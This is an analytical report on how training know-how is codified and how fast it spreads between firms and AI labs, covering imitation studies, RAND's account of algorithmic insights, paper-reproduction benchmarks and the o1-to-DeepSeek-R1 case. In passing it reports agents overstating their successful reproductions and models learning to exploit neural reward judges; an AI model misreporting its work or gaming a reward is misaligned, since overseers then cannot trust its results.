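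Staff departures may have mattered too. *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective* (Balzano and Giachetti, 2026) reviews 40 studies of how fast firms copy one another. It lists findings that imitation was faster when key employees moved from the innovator to the imitator, slower when the innovator kept developing the product, and no different when the innovator had its own manufacturing skills. The finding on continued development matches the Swedish result so closely that all three may come from Zander and Kogut's data, in which case they don't separately confirm that result.

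With only 35 innovations, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of codification on imitation. The sample also leaves out some of the most relevant cases, because a product that rivals copied within months might never have reached the sales and growth needed to get on the list. The study therefore probably provides little evidence about very fast imitation.

### Why the two speeds can differ

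A new factory learns from the manuals and trainers its owner provides. A rival normally gets neither, so the manual's clarity makes little difference to it. The rival has to work from what it can observe and what it already knows, which is why common process knowledge would matter so much. For example, a bearing maker might need 18 months to teach precise grinding to a new workforce abroad, while an established competitor that already grinds steel to the same tolerance could copy a new bearing in six months.

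Transfer and imitation times also have different endpoints. A transfer succeeds when the new factory can use the owner's process, whereas imitation succeeds when a rival puts a comparable product on sale, however it was made.

A long delay before imitation doesn't necessarily mean copying was difficult. Balzano and Giachetti distinguish the time a firm needs to copy something from the time it chooses to wait. A phone maker with its own designers might reproduce a competitor's feature within months, while a firm with fewer resources might take years. But a capable firm may also wait to see whether customers want the feature. A rival might have waited three years to see whether the air-cushioned mower would sell, then built one in six months. Its inventor would then have had three and a half years without competition, very little of it due to know-how.

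### The replication dilemma

In *Knowledge of the firm, combinative capabilities, and the replication of technology*, Kogut and Zander had described the paradox that a firm trying to grow by replicating its technology makes imitation by others more likely. To open factories quickly, the firm codifies what its staff know in rules and documents that newcomers can follow, and a competitor who got hold of them could follow them too. The 1995 study calls this a dilemma, which can confuse readers because Winter and Szulanski, as D'Adderio (2014) notes, use "replication dilemma" for the choice between copying a template exactly and adapting it.

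In an invented example, the firm needs 24 months to start production abroad without a manual, and rivals catch up everywhere after 60 months. It then has 60 months without competition at home and 36 in each foreign market. With a manual, it starts abroad after 9 months, but rivals catch up after 48, so it has 48 months at home and 39 in each foreign market. The firm therefore loses 12 months at home and gains 3 in each market abroad by writing the manual. If all the markets are equally valuable and the foreign factories open at the same time, the manual is worth writing only if the firm enters at least five foreign markets.

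If the manual did not help rivals at all, the firm would gain 15 months in every foreign market and lose nothing at home except the effort of writing it. The Swedish results are closer to this case, so they make the dilemma look milder than the theory suggests. But those results describe the ordinary situation, in which most manuals stay inside the firm. A competitor that obtained a complete manual might save years, and a sample of 35 innovations could easily include no such case.

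Kogut and Zander's answer to the dilemma is to keep innovating, so that rivals are always copying an old version. Their finding on continued improvement supports this. But each change also makes the firm's manuals out of date and gives its foreign factories something new to learn.

### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for a 1985 study of how fast technological information leaks. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop something new within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had information on the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year.

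If a project takes three years, rivals typically know about it by the time it is a third to half finished, so they can start their own project before there is any product to copy. These estimates must be rough, though, because a firm rarely sees when a rival learns something.

Mansfield's figures measure how quickly information leaks, but a rival may have the details of a process long before it can run it, as some would-be builders of the TEA laser found. When the details leak after about a year, a well-prepared rival can begin trying to imitate the process, but it may need longer to succeed.

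*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the most common delay before one firm's work cites another's. For the same companies, this was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's partly because a citation appears only after the reader has done some work and published it. The gap between science and technology is probably due in part to scientists publishing quickly to claim priority. If so, writing speeds up leakage when the documents are public, even though a firm's private manuals seem to make little difference.

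Leaks also reduce how much a firm loses by disclosing something. If a competitor would learn a detail in month 12 anyway, a firm that reveals it in month 3 loses nine months of secrecy. That loss could still be large in a fast-moving field, but it is much smaller than the loss of a secret that would otherwise have lasted for decades.

Information of this kind can get out through suppliers and customers who deal with several firms, professional meetings, patent applications and conversations between engineers. Mansfield's averages do not separate these routes. People who change jobs are a separate case because they can take unwritten know-how with them as well as information.

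### Hiring people who know

Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, studied companies founded between 1977 and 1997 by former employees of disk drive makers. The more capable the old employer was when the founders started their company, the more capable the new company tended to be, as one would expect if the founders took know-how with them.

The same pattern would also appear if the best disk drive makers hired the most talented people, who would have started good companies wherever they had worked before. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing founders who left the same employer before and after it mastered a new technology. If only the later leavers' companies were good at that technology, talent alone could hardly explain the difference.

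Agarwal and colleagues also found that employers good at both developing technology and opening new markets produced fewer of these companies than employers good at only one. One plausible reason is that engineers leave when their employer develops a good idea but fails to sell it, so a firm that can use its own discoveries may lose fewer of the people who made them.

Unlike a founder, who can build a company around what they know, a new recruit joins one that already has its own habits. Kogut and Zander argue in *Knowledge of the firm, combinative capabilities, and the replication of technology* that hiring new workers is not the same as changing a firm's skills, because much of a firm's knowledge lies in how its people cooperate. On this view, one engineer hired from a successful team brings only part of what made it successful.

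Ahlin et al. (2013) are more optimistic about recruitment. They used Swedish records linking employees to employers to identify firms that began continuous research and development after previously doing none. Their findings support the idea that such firms can build the necessary routines by recruiting experienced research staff. But a firm that has decided to start research will hire researchers whether or not they bring useful routines, so the hiring could be a result of the decision rather than a cause of its success. The recruits also may not have come from competitors.

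Both views could be right if it matters how many people move and whether they have worked together. Five colleagues who move as a group can bring some of their ways of cooperating to the new firm. Leaving know-how unwritten therefore protects a firm unevenly, because it gives a thief fewer documents to steal but makes the people who have the know-how more valuable to a rival.

### Taking the product apart

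Anyone who buys a product can examine it. Two studies in Balzano and Giachetti's review found that firms copy products faster than processes, which fits Teece and colleagues' point that a firm can profit from a process without showing it to outsiders. Rivals also copied more slowly when what they were copying was complex or patented. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) complained that evidence on how well patents prevent imitation was scattered, and a single result does little to change that.

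A rival can sometimes learn more from a product than from a document about it. Anyone with a working TEA laser could have measured the wire lengths that the circuit diagrams left out. A chemist could have compared Henry Bessemer's own steel with a licensee's brittle steel and looked for the difference. In this way, a rival can find the features that matter even if the owner does not know what they are.

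Other know-how leaves little trace. A finished steel bar doesn't show how many earlier bars cracked or what the foreman did when the furnace ran too hot. A rival may therefore know exactly what to make and still spend years learning to make it cheaply and reliably.

Studies that use product launches to time imitation can miss the difference between learning to design a technology and buying it. In one study that Balzano and Giachetti describe, researchers counted the months between a technology's first appearance in a mobile phone, such as Bluetooth in an Ericsson handset, and its appearance in each competitor's phones. A competitor would count as an imitator whether it had learned to design the necessary parts or bought them from a supplier.

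### Knowing that something works

A firm can gain from hearing that a rival's project has succeeded, even if it never examines the product and learns nothing about how to make it. Suppose a project would cost £10 million and earn £50 million if it succeeded. A firm that gives it a one-in-ten chance expects to earn £5 million, so it does not start. Once a competitor announces success, the firm knows the project is possible and might put its own chances at six in ten. Even if competition halved the reward, the firm would expect to earn £15 million, so the project would be worth starting.

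Learning where to look is worth more. Suppose a firm has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes six months to test. Trying them one at a time in random order will take 33 months on average. If the firm learns that the answer is one of two, the average falls to 9 months. A list of the eight that failed would save as much time. Klaus Fuchs's documents and the Smyth Report similarly narrowed the Soviet bomb team's search.

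Firms seem to respond to one another's choices. Most of the studies on this question that Balzano and Giachetti reviewed found that firms imitated faster when more of their competitors had already made the same move, though one study of entry into foreign markets found the opposite. The usual pattern has at least two explanations besides learning: firms may copy to avoid falling behind, or they may all be reacting to the same change in the market. British mobile phone sellers copied the market leader's technologies faster when demand and technology were uncertain. This fits the learning explanation better, because evidence that something works should be most useful when firms are uncertain.

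A rival can also draw the wrong lesson from success. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen et al., 2020) quotes the economist Armen Alchian's observation that firms copy whatever successful companies have in common. Even if ten profitable steelmakers all use the same shape of vessel, twenty that went bankrupt may have used it too. And a success shows only that a method worked in one setting. Bessemer's licensees had good reason to buy a licence because they knew his process worked, but they couldn't tell from his success that the ore might be a problem.

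### Reaching the same result another way

A competitor that hires away a team may acquire a practice much as its owner uses it, while one that examines the product or hears of its success has to devise its own. Customers may not care about the difference, as with Matsushita's bread machine, so tacitness can protect the original practice without protecting the profits from it. For example, a steelmaker that removed impurities by a different method from Bessemer's would still have sold sound steel.

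Leaks are also hard to identify because firms can make similar choices without copying each other. Balzano and Giachetti count something as imitation only if a firm deliberately copies a particular rival, so they exclude similarities that arise by chance. When two companies launch nearly identical products a few months apart, the launch dates alone don't show whether one copied the other or both responded to the same cheap new component.

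A rival that matches the result may still lack skills that matter later. Kogut and Zander suggest that technologies that are hard to codify can serve as platforms for entering future markets, because a firm can recombine the skills behind them to make something new. A competitor that copied only the product would have less to build on for the next version. But a competitor that had to work out its own way of making the product might well have developed equally useful skills, because finding a method teaches a firm a good deal about why it works.

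## What frontier training craft consists of and how much of it is written

AI labs probably write down more of their craft than most manufacturers do. Their engineers control training through code, which is already text, and their computers can log every step of a run, including runs that fail. A lab therefore usually has a record of its failures, while a steelworks may keep no record of the bars that cracked.

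But code records only what the engineers chose, and a log records what happened next. Either may omit why they made a choice and what they had tried before. Suppose a settings file sets the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to 0.0003. A rival with the file would know the number but not whether 0.0006 would have worked just as well or ruined the run.

### Seven parts of the craft

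Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers make it more useful with worked examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores on practice tasks.

The table divides the craft into seven parts. Nobody has measured how much of each part labs write down, so the entries are rough judgments.

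| Part of the craft | Where it usually sits | Dependence on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the design of the network) | Code and design documents | Strong: the design has to suit the chips and the amount of data |
| Data selection and mixture | Filtering code and lists of sources, with many of the reasons in people's heads | Strong: the best mixture depends on the model's size and later training |
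| Training schedule | Settings files | Strong: good settings change with the model and the data |
| Reinforcement learning set-up | Code, collections of tasks and run logs | Very strong: it starts from whatever pretraining produced |
| Large-cluster engineering (keeping thousands of chips working together) | Code, run logs and engineers' experience | Moderate: much of it depends more on the hardware than on the model |
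| Diagnosis of failing runs | Run logs and people | Very strong: faults in different parts can cause the same symptom |
| Judgment about which experiments to run | Mostly people | Very strong: it concerns all the other parts |

Engineers have to write down the architecture, data mixture and schedule in precise terms because a computer carries them out. But they can act on a suspicion that a chip is faulty, or drop an experiment on a hunch, without stating a reason.

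How labs organise their staff suggests that the parts of frontier training interact a great deal. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs and its author's experience of training open models. It recommends keeping the core modelling team small, preferably in one room, and giving separate teams only work that doesn't require joint design. A lab can easily add people to collect data or write evaluations, but it apparently can't as easily expand the small group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data, because pretraining has only a few large runs a year and every improvement has to fit into one of them.

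Interconnects also describes some hoarding of information as inevitable because the best employees hold so much of the know-how. One prized skill is managing "yolo runs", in which a team commits to a technical decision that its experiments don't yet support. This is some evidence that judgment stays with people, but it comes from one practitioner relaying anonymous sources. It also doesn't show that anyone tried to write the judgment down and failed. Teams may not have tried, because people who work in one room on methods that change every few months have little reason to write a manual.

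### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights broadly, counting an idea's practical implementation as well as the idea itself. They do so because a thief would care less about which part of the craft an idea belongs to than about how to get it and what it is worth. They exclude computing power, raw datasets, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and public knowledge that a lab hasn't built into something of its own.

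They sort these insights into three categories:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights** include architectures, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computing power. They have brought large and lasting gains, and many people on a research team often need access to them.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.
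- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model faster, cheaper or better to use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

Diagnosis and judgment have no category of their own, although the definition is wide enough to include them. The detailed examples in the report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come almost entirely from published papers. That makes sense for a public document about secrets, but it favours know-how that someone managed to write down, so the examples can't show how much valuable know-how remains unwritten.

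Four properties affect how easily an insight could leak: size, access, medium and observability. Size is how much there is to convey. A new prompt format might take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline might run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is how many employees need the insight for their work. Medium is where it is held, such as in code, a slide or someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider could work out from the finished system. Anyone can notice that a model reasons at length before answering, but outsiders may be unable to detect a subtle training trick.

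An insight's value to a rival also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it, which might be weeks or years.

Medium is the closest of these to tacitness, but an insight can exist in several media at once. A rival needs only one good copy, so a leaked document containing a recipe exposes it even if developers also carry it in their heads.

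Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that an insight's strategic value doesn't seem to correlate strongly with how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Attention lets a model weigh how relevant different parts of a text are to one another. It changed the field profoundly, yet it is compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Ideas like this are why the tacit share of the craft should be measured by value.

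The conclusion rests on expert judgment. The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and interviewed eight experts individually. The experts rated how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work. They didn't score a sample of insights for value and ease of defence, so nobody calculated a correlation between the two. Most participants specialised in security and only one had expertise in AI research, so they were better placed to judge how a secret might get out than what a rival could do with it.

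The attention example also looks more convincing in hindsight. Someone who overheard the idea before its publication would have had to recognise that it was more important than the many other ideas researchers were discussing. A leak is most dangerous when the listener already knows that the lab has achieved something remarkable and needs only a hint about how.

### Public recipes and logbooks

Open-model developers publish much of what frontier labs keep secret, but their training recipes can still leave out useful know-how. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excluded earlier research and the experiments that compared architectures, algorithms and data. Readers of the recipe benefit from those experiments without paying for them, but they don't necessarily learn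 which alternatives failed. They may need to know that if they have to change the recipe.

Tülu 3, an open post-training project at the research institute Ai2, shows how large that hidden search can be. According to Interconnects, the team worked from mid-July to late November 2024 and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. A few belonged to competitors or came from the middle of a run, but hundreds were experimental runs. At least 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion.

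More than 20 people wrote Tülu 3, but Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply its methods, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. If these estimates are roughly right, a good document saves a capable reader most of the resources the original work required, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training craft is mostly tacit. But they are one practitioner's estimates, and nobody has tested them by giving the documents to a new team and timing its work.

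They also concern post-training, which is cheaper than pretraining and easier for outsiders to attempt. Even in post-training, the Tülu team found it harder to move its methods to a different base model than to a larger version of the same one. A rival lab would nearly always have a different base model, so it would probably have to repeat some of the search.

Logbooks record problems that a tidy recipe leaves out. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Over about two months of training, hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, suddenly climbed, the engineers could often recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They also tried a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model) partway through,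 saw progress stall, and switched back.

When the loss rises during training, anyone can copy the remedy of returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. It is harder to judge whether the loss will recover by itself, and a wrong guess wastes computing time on either a fruitless wait or an unnecessary restart. A logbook helps by showing readers many such decisions and what followed. But each entry comes from one model on one set of machines, and nobody repeated that part of the run with the opposite decision.

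A more recent case shows how small the missing detail can be. In 2025, the AI company Hugging Face published a long playbook about training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. After about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor's results had led them to expect. They eventually found that the code had given the same random starting numbers to chips holding different parts of the model. They fixed the error and restarted training.

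Like the capacitor lead in the TEA laser, the fault was hard to find but takes only a sentence to explain. A team without the earlier model for comparison might never have noticed it. Much of what experienced engineers know about failing runs probably consists of facts like this one, which could be written down but haven't been.

### Rebuilding results from papers

We can test whether text is enough by giving someone a paper and seeing whether they can reproduce its results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents this task for 20 machine learning papers, without access to the original code. The agents were language models that could write and run programs by themselves. The researchers and the papers' authors drew up 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, weighted by importance, so an agent could earn partial credit.

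The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work (best of three attempts), while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The human score may partly reflect the deadline, since Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper takes an expert at least several days. The papers alone were not quite enough to set the task, and their authors had to supply clarifications for every one, much as the American builders of the TEA laser had to telephone the people whose article they were following.

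Agents have improved since then. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists only one score, 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. It doesn't specify whether this is for the full test or for an easier version that grades only the code, on which o1 had already reached 43.4%, so it isn't safe to conclude that scores have tripled.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much the material released with a paper matters for reproducing its results. They asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The papers fell into three groups, according to what their authors had released.

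| What the agent received besides the paper | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 41% with everything and 12% without code. This suggests that papers leave out details that the code contains. The comparison is imperfect because the groups contained different papers, and papers released with everything may also have simpler methods or clearer writing. For the other three agents, having the trained weights made little difference.

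Many attempts failed for reasons other than missing information. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of the computing time allowed. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main fault was that the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their results probably understate what the best agents could do with the same papers.

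They also had no people attempt the same papers, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because of the paper's description or its own ability to follow it. But they cite an earlier effort, published in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. That rate is far higher than any agent's in the group without code. The papers and standards were different, but the result suggests that a patient expert can often rebuild a result from text.

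Different readers can also get different results from the same paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from another large AI conference. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers. Participants confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers but fully reproduced only 266, about 12%. Some claims went unconfirmed because materials were missing or the tests were run at a smaller scale than the original, so an unconfirmed claim isn't necessarily false.

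### Does the kind of text matter?

Most of those papers have little to do with building large language models. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to training craft. It draws on a public contest to train GPT-2, a small model, as fast as possible. In about a year, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. For 19 of the records they set along the way, the researchers gave AI agents the previous record's code and asked them to match the improvement.

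They scored each attempt by the share of the improvement it recovered. If the old record was 10 minutes, the new one was 6, and the agent's version took 8, the score would be

(10 − 8) / (10 − 6) = 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 40% when given the change as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. It averaged between 16% and 26% with a prose description, depending on how the agent searched for solutions, and between 12% and 25% with a short imitation of a research paper. How much a document reveals therefore depends on its form as well as its topic. The ranking of these formats didn't hold for every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did best with the imitation paper.

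In another test, Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three kinds of hint but had it build each improvement on its own previous attempt instead of the contestants' code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, about 20% of the second and none of the third. Starting from the contestants' code, it had recovered about 60% of the second. Small differences in the starting point seem to have made the next instructions much less useful, as one would expect if the choices interact. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but a lab trying to use part of a rival's recipe would face the same problem.

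Agents can sometimes fill the gaps by experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several projects that do this. In one, by Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits a small model's training code and uses an automatic score to check whether each change helped. Such an agent doesn't need a complete recipe if it starts close enough to a good one and can test changes with little compute.

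Tests that need little computing are less common near the frontier. Even at the modest end of this range, the agents in *RECLAIM* succeeded in only one of 48 attempts. These attempts were on the group of papers with the largest computing allowance, equivalent to one high-end chip running for four days. The agents used just 6.2% of that allowance, so more computing alone wouldn't have helped. A frontier pretraining run needs many thousands of times more computing than the allowance, and no public experiment has tested whether anyone could rebuild one from text.

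### What changes when AI agents write the code

Coding agents give labs a new reason to write things down, because engineers have to tell the agent what they want, and those instructions leave a record. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more recorded know-how, since an agent can write thousands of lines without explaining any of them.

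*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI wrote down what its coding agents needed to know. Three engineers, later seven, spent five months building a software product of about a million lines without writing any of the code themselves. The agents couldn't use anything that existed only in a chat thread, an online document or someone's head, so the team moved more and more of this knowledge into the project's files, including design documents, plans and decision logs. When reviewers kept making the same comment, the team recorded it as a rule or enforced it with a program.

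Cowan, David and Foray argued that whether people write know-how down depends mostly on the cost and on who would gain. AI agents change both, because they can do much of the writing and every later agent can use the result. A preference that a senior engineer used to explain to each new colleague may now be worth writing down after the first explanation.

The OpenAI team also found that a single large instruction file quickly went out of date and distracted the agents from their tasks. The engineers replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents, and had an agent look for outdated documents. Agents also copied poor practices from existing code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. A written practice can therefore spread through a project without anyone deciding that it is good.

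Lopopolo's team was building an ordinary software product, where an agent can often check within minutes whether a change works. Training a model gives slower and less certain feedback. The team's agents also still left decisions that needed judgment to people. The case shows that a lab can write down much more of its know-how when it has a reason to, but it doesn't show that a lab can write down how to choose a data mixture for a model that will take months to train.

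Agents seem to be taking on some of that judgment too. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code* describes an internal study of sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Another Claude model compared the next steps suggested by the person and the AI, and rated the AI's as better in a meaningful share of cases. A Claude model may favour suggestions that resemble its own, so the exact share matters less than the kind of work involved. These sessions leave a written record of diagnosis that engineers used to do in their heads.

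If a model becomes good at diagnosing failures, some of that skill will be stored in its weights. The skill will still be tacit in the sense that nobody can read the weights as a set of instructions. But anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and a rival may be able to use the skill by paying for access to the model. Tacitness has usually protected know-how because people take years to train and can't be copied, but a skill held in a model lacks that protection.

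Agents can also record failures, which research papers tend to omit. The instructions for Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* event required each agent to set up a logbook before doing anything else and to update it as it worked. Participants produced 6,816 logbooks. A lab that did the same with its own experiments would soon have a detailed record of what didn't work, which could save a rival that obtained it a lot of searching.

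Such a record could also mislead its readers. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but an independent check confirmed only 73 in all. One agent claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Someone who has only the agent's log may not know that a result looked suspicious, as an engineer who remembers the experiment might.

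More complete internal records give a thief more to take, and the agents that use them create new ways for know-how to spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a lab's files might show restricted information to employees who aren't cleared to see it. The measures they list for labs trying to keep out the most capable state-backed attackers include a ban on assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. This material reaches a rival through a safety document only if someone puts it there, but an agent drafting one could include a revealing detail that its human reviewer misses.

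Agents also help the reader of a document. In *RECLAIM*, an attempt to reproduce a paper cost about $12 on average, so a rival could afford hundreds of tries at a small experiment that a document describes only loosely. It couldn't afford hundreds of full pretraining runs, so it would still need people or models able to judge from small experiments which version was worth a full run.

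## How fast training craft spreads between AI labs

Measured leads between AI labs last months. If training craft decided which lab led and also stayed in people's heads, leads should last years, because every follower would have to build the same judgment from its own failed runs. Most of the measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

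### How far followers trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI capability and found when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

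How far open-weight models lag depends on the day of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of about four months on its general index since January 2026. An earlier estimate from the group was three months.

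The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. The top open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. But a few more points for GLM-5.3 would barely change the 6-7 month estimate, because another closed model had already reached 165 in April.

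The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, and found it four to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on longer attacks against simulated networks. Open-weight models AISI had tested earlier were six to ten months behind.

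The measured gap depends on the kind of test outside cybersecurity too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, sometimes by accident, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide, unless they also test harder skills. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own work. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so a model three months behind on an index may be further behind in use.

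All these lags are measured between public releases. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is longer. Computing power also affects the gap, since a Chinese lab could know everything an American lab knows and still trail because it has fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

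Chips are probably only part of the explanation, though. Amazon, which runs some of the world's largest data centres, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but by Raschka's count it was 175 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three times as far as Kimi had been at release. Amazon may have started later or put fewer people on the project. Still, the comparison suggests that a rich company can't reach the frontier through spending alone.

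It also shows that the usual headline figure is for the fastest of many followers. That figure matters to a lab worried about leakage, since a single successful rival is enough to end its lead. But a lab hoping to teach a particular partner should expect slower progress, closer to the typical follower's.

Closed labs also catch up with one another, even though they publish few of their methods. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The four-month lag of open-weight models is about eight points on the index, so a three-point gap would be very roughly six weeks.

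### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI kept the work behind its o1 model secret for about ten months. o1 was a reasoning model, which means that before answering it wrote out a long chain of thought in which it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) dates a forerunner called Q* to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024.

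OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave rivals useful information about the o1 model. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily with both more of this training and more time to think about each question. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. The announcement also included a few complete chains of thought as examples.

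OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not describe the learning algorithm, the practice problems or how OpenAI scored answers. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, so a rival could not easily collect the raw reasoning and train on it. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Three weeks later, three of o1's developers discussed the model in a public OpenAI talk, again in general terms.

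The Chinese lab DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. It did not start from nothing. It had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which its researchers had published in early 2024, before o1 appeared. As described by DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the central method works like this:

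1. The model answers the same question 16 times.
2. A program marks each answer by comparing it with a known solution or, for code, by running tests. It also rewards the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.
3. GRPO turns each reward r into an "advantage", which measures how much better or worse that answer was than the others: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

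If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME.

DeepSeek had to find out for itself which rewards would work. It avoided using a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges. R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added several stages for the final R1. These included training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and rewarding the model for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

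None of this shows how OpenAI trained o1, so DeepSeek may have reached a similar result by a different method, which Teece and colleagues would call emulation. It is also unclear how much the announcement helped, since DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. It probably helped by showing that this line of work deserved far more resources than the others.

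The lag depends heavily on the starting date. DeepSeek caught up just over four months after o1's announcement, but about 14 months after the first sign of Q*. The longer figure overstates the time needed to catch up, because Q* in November 2023 was presumably much weaker than o1. But the shorter one leaves out the ten months in which OpenAI knew something that most of its competitors did not.

### What others could do with the R1 paper

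DeepSeek published far more than OpenAI had, including the model's weights and a description of each training stage. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's paper also recorded two attempts that failed early in the project and explained why DeepSeek abandoned them. One used a model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through a tree of possible steps.

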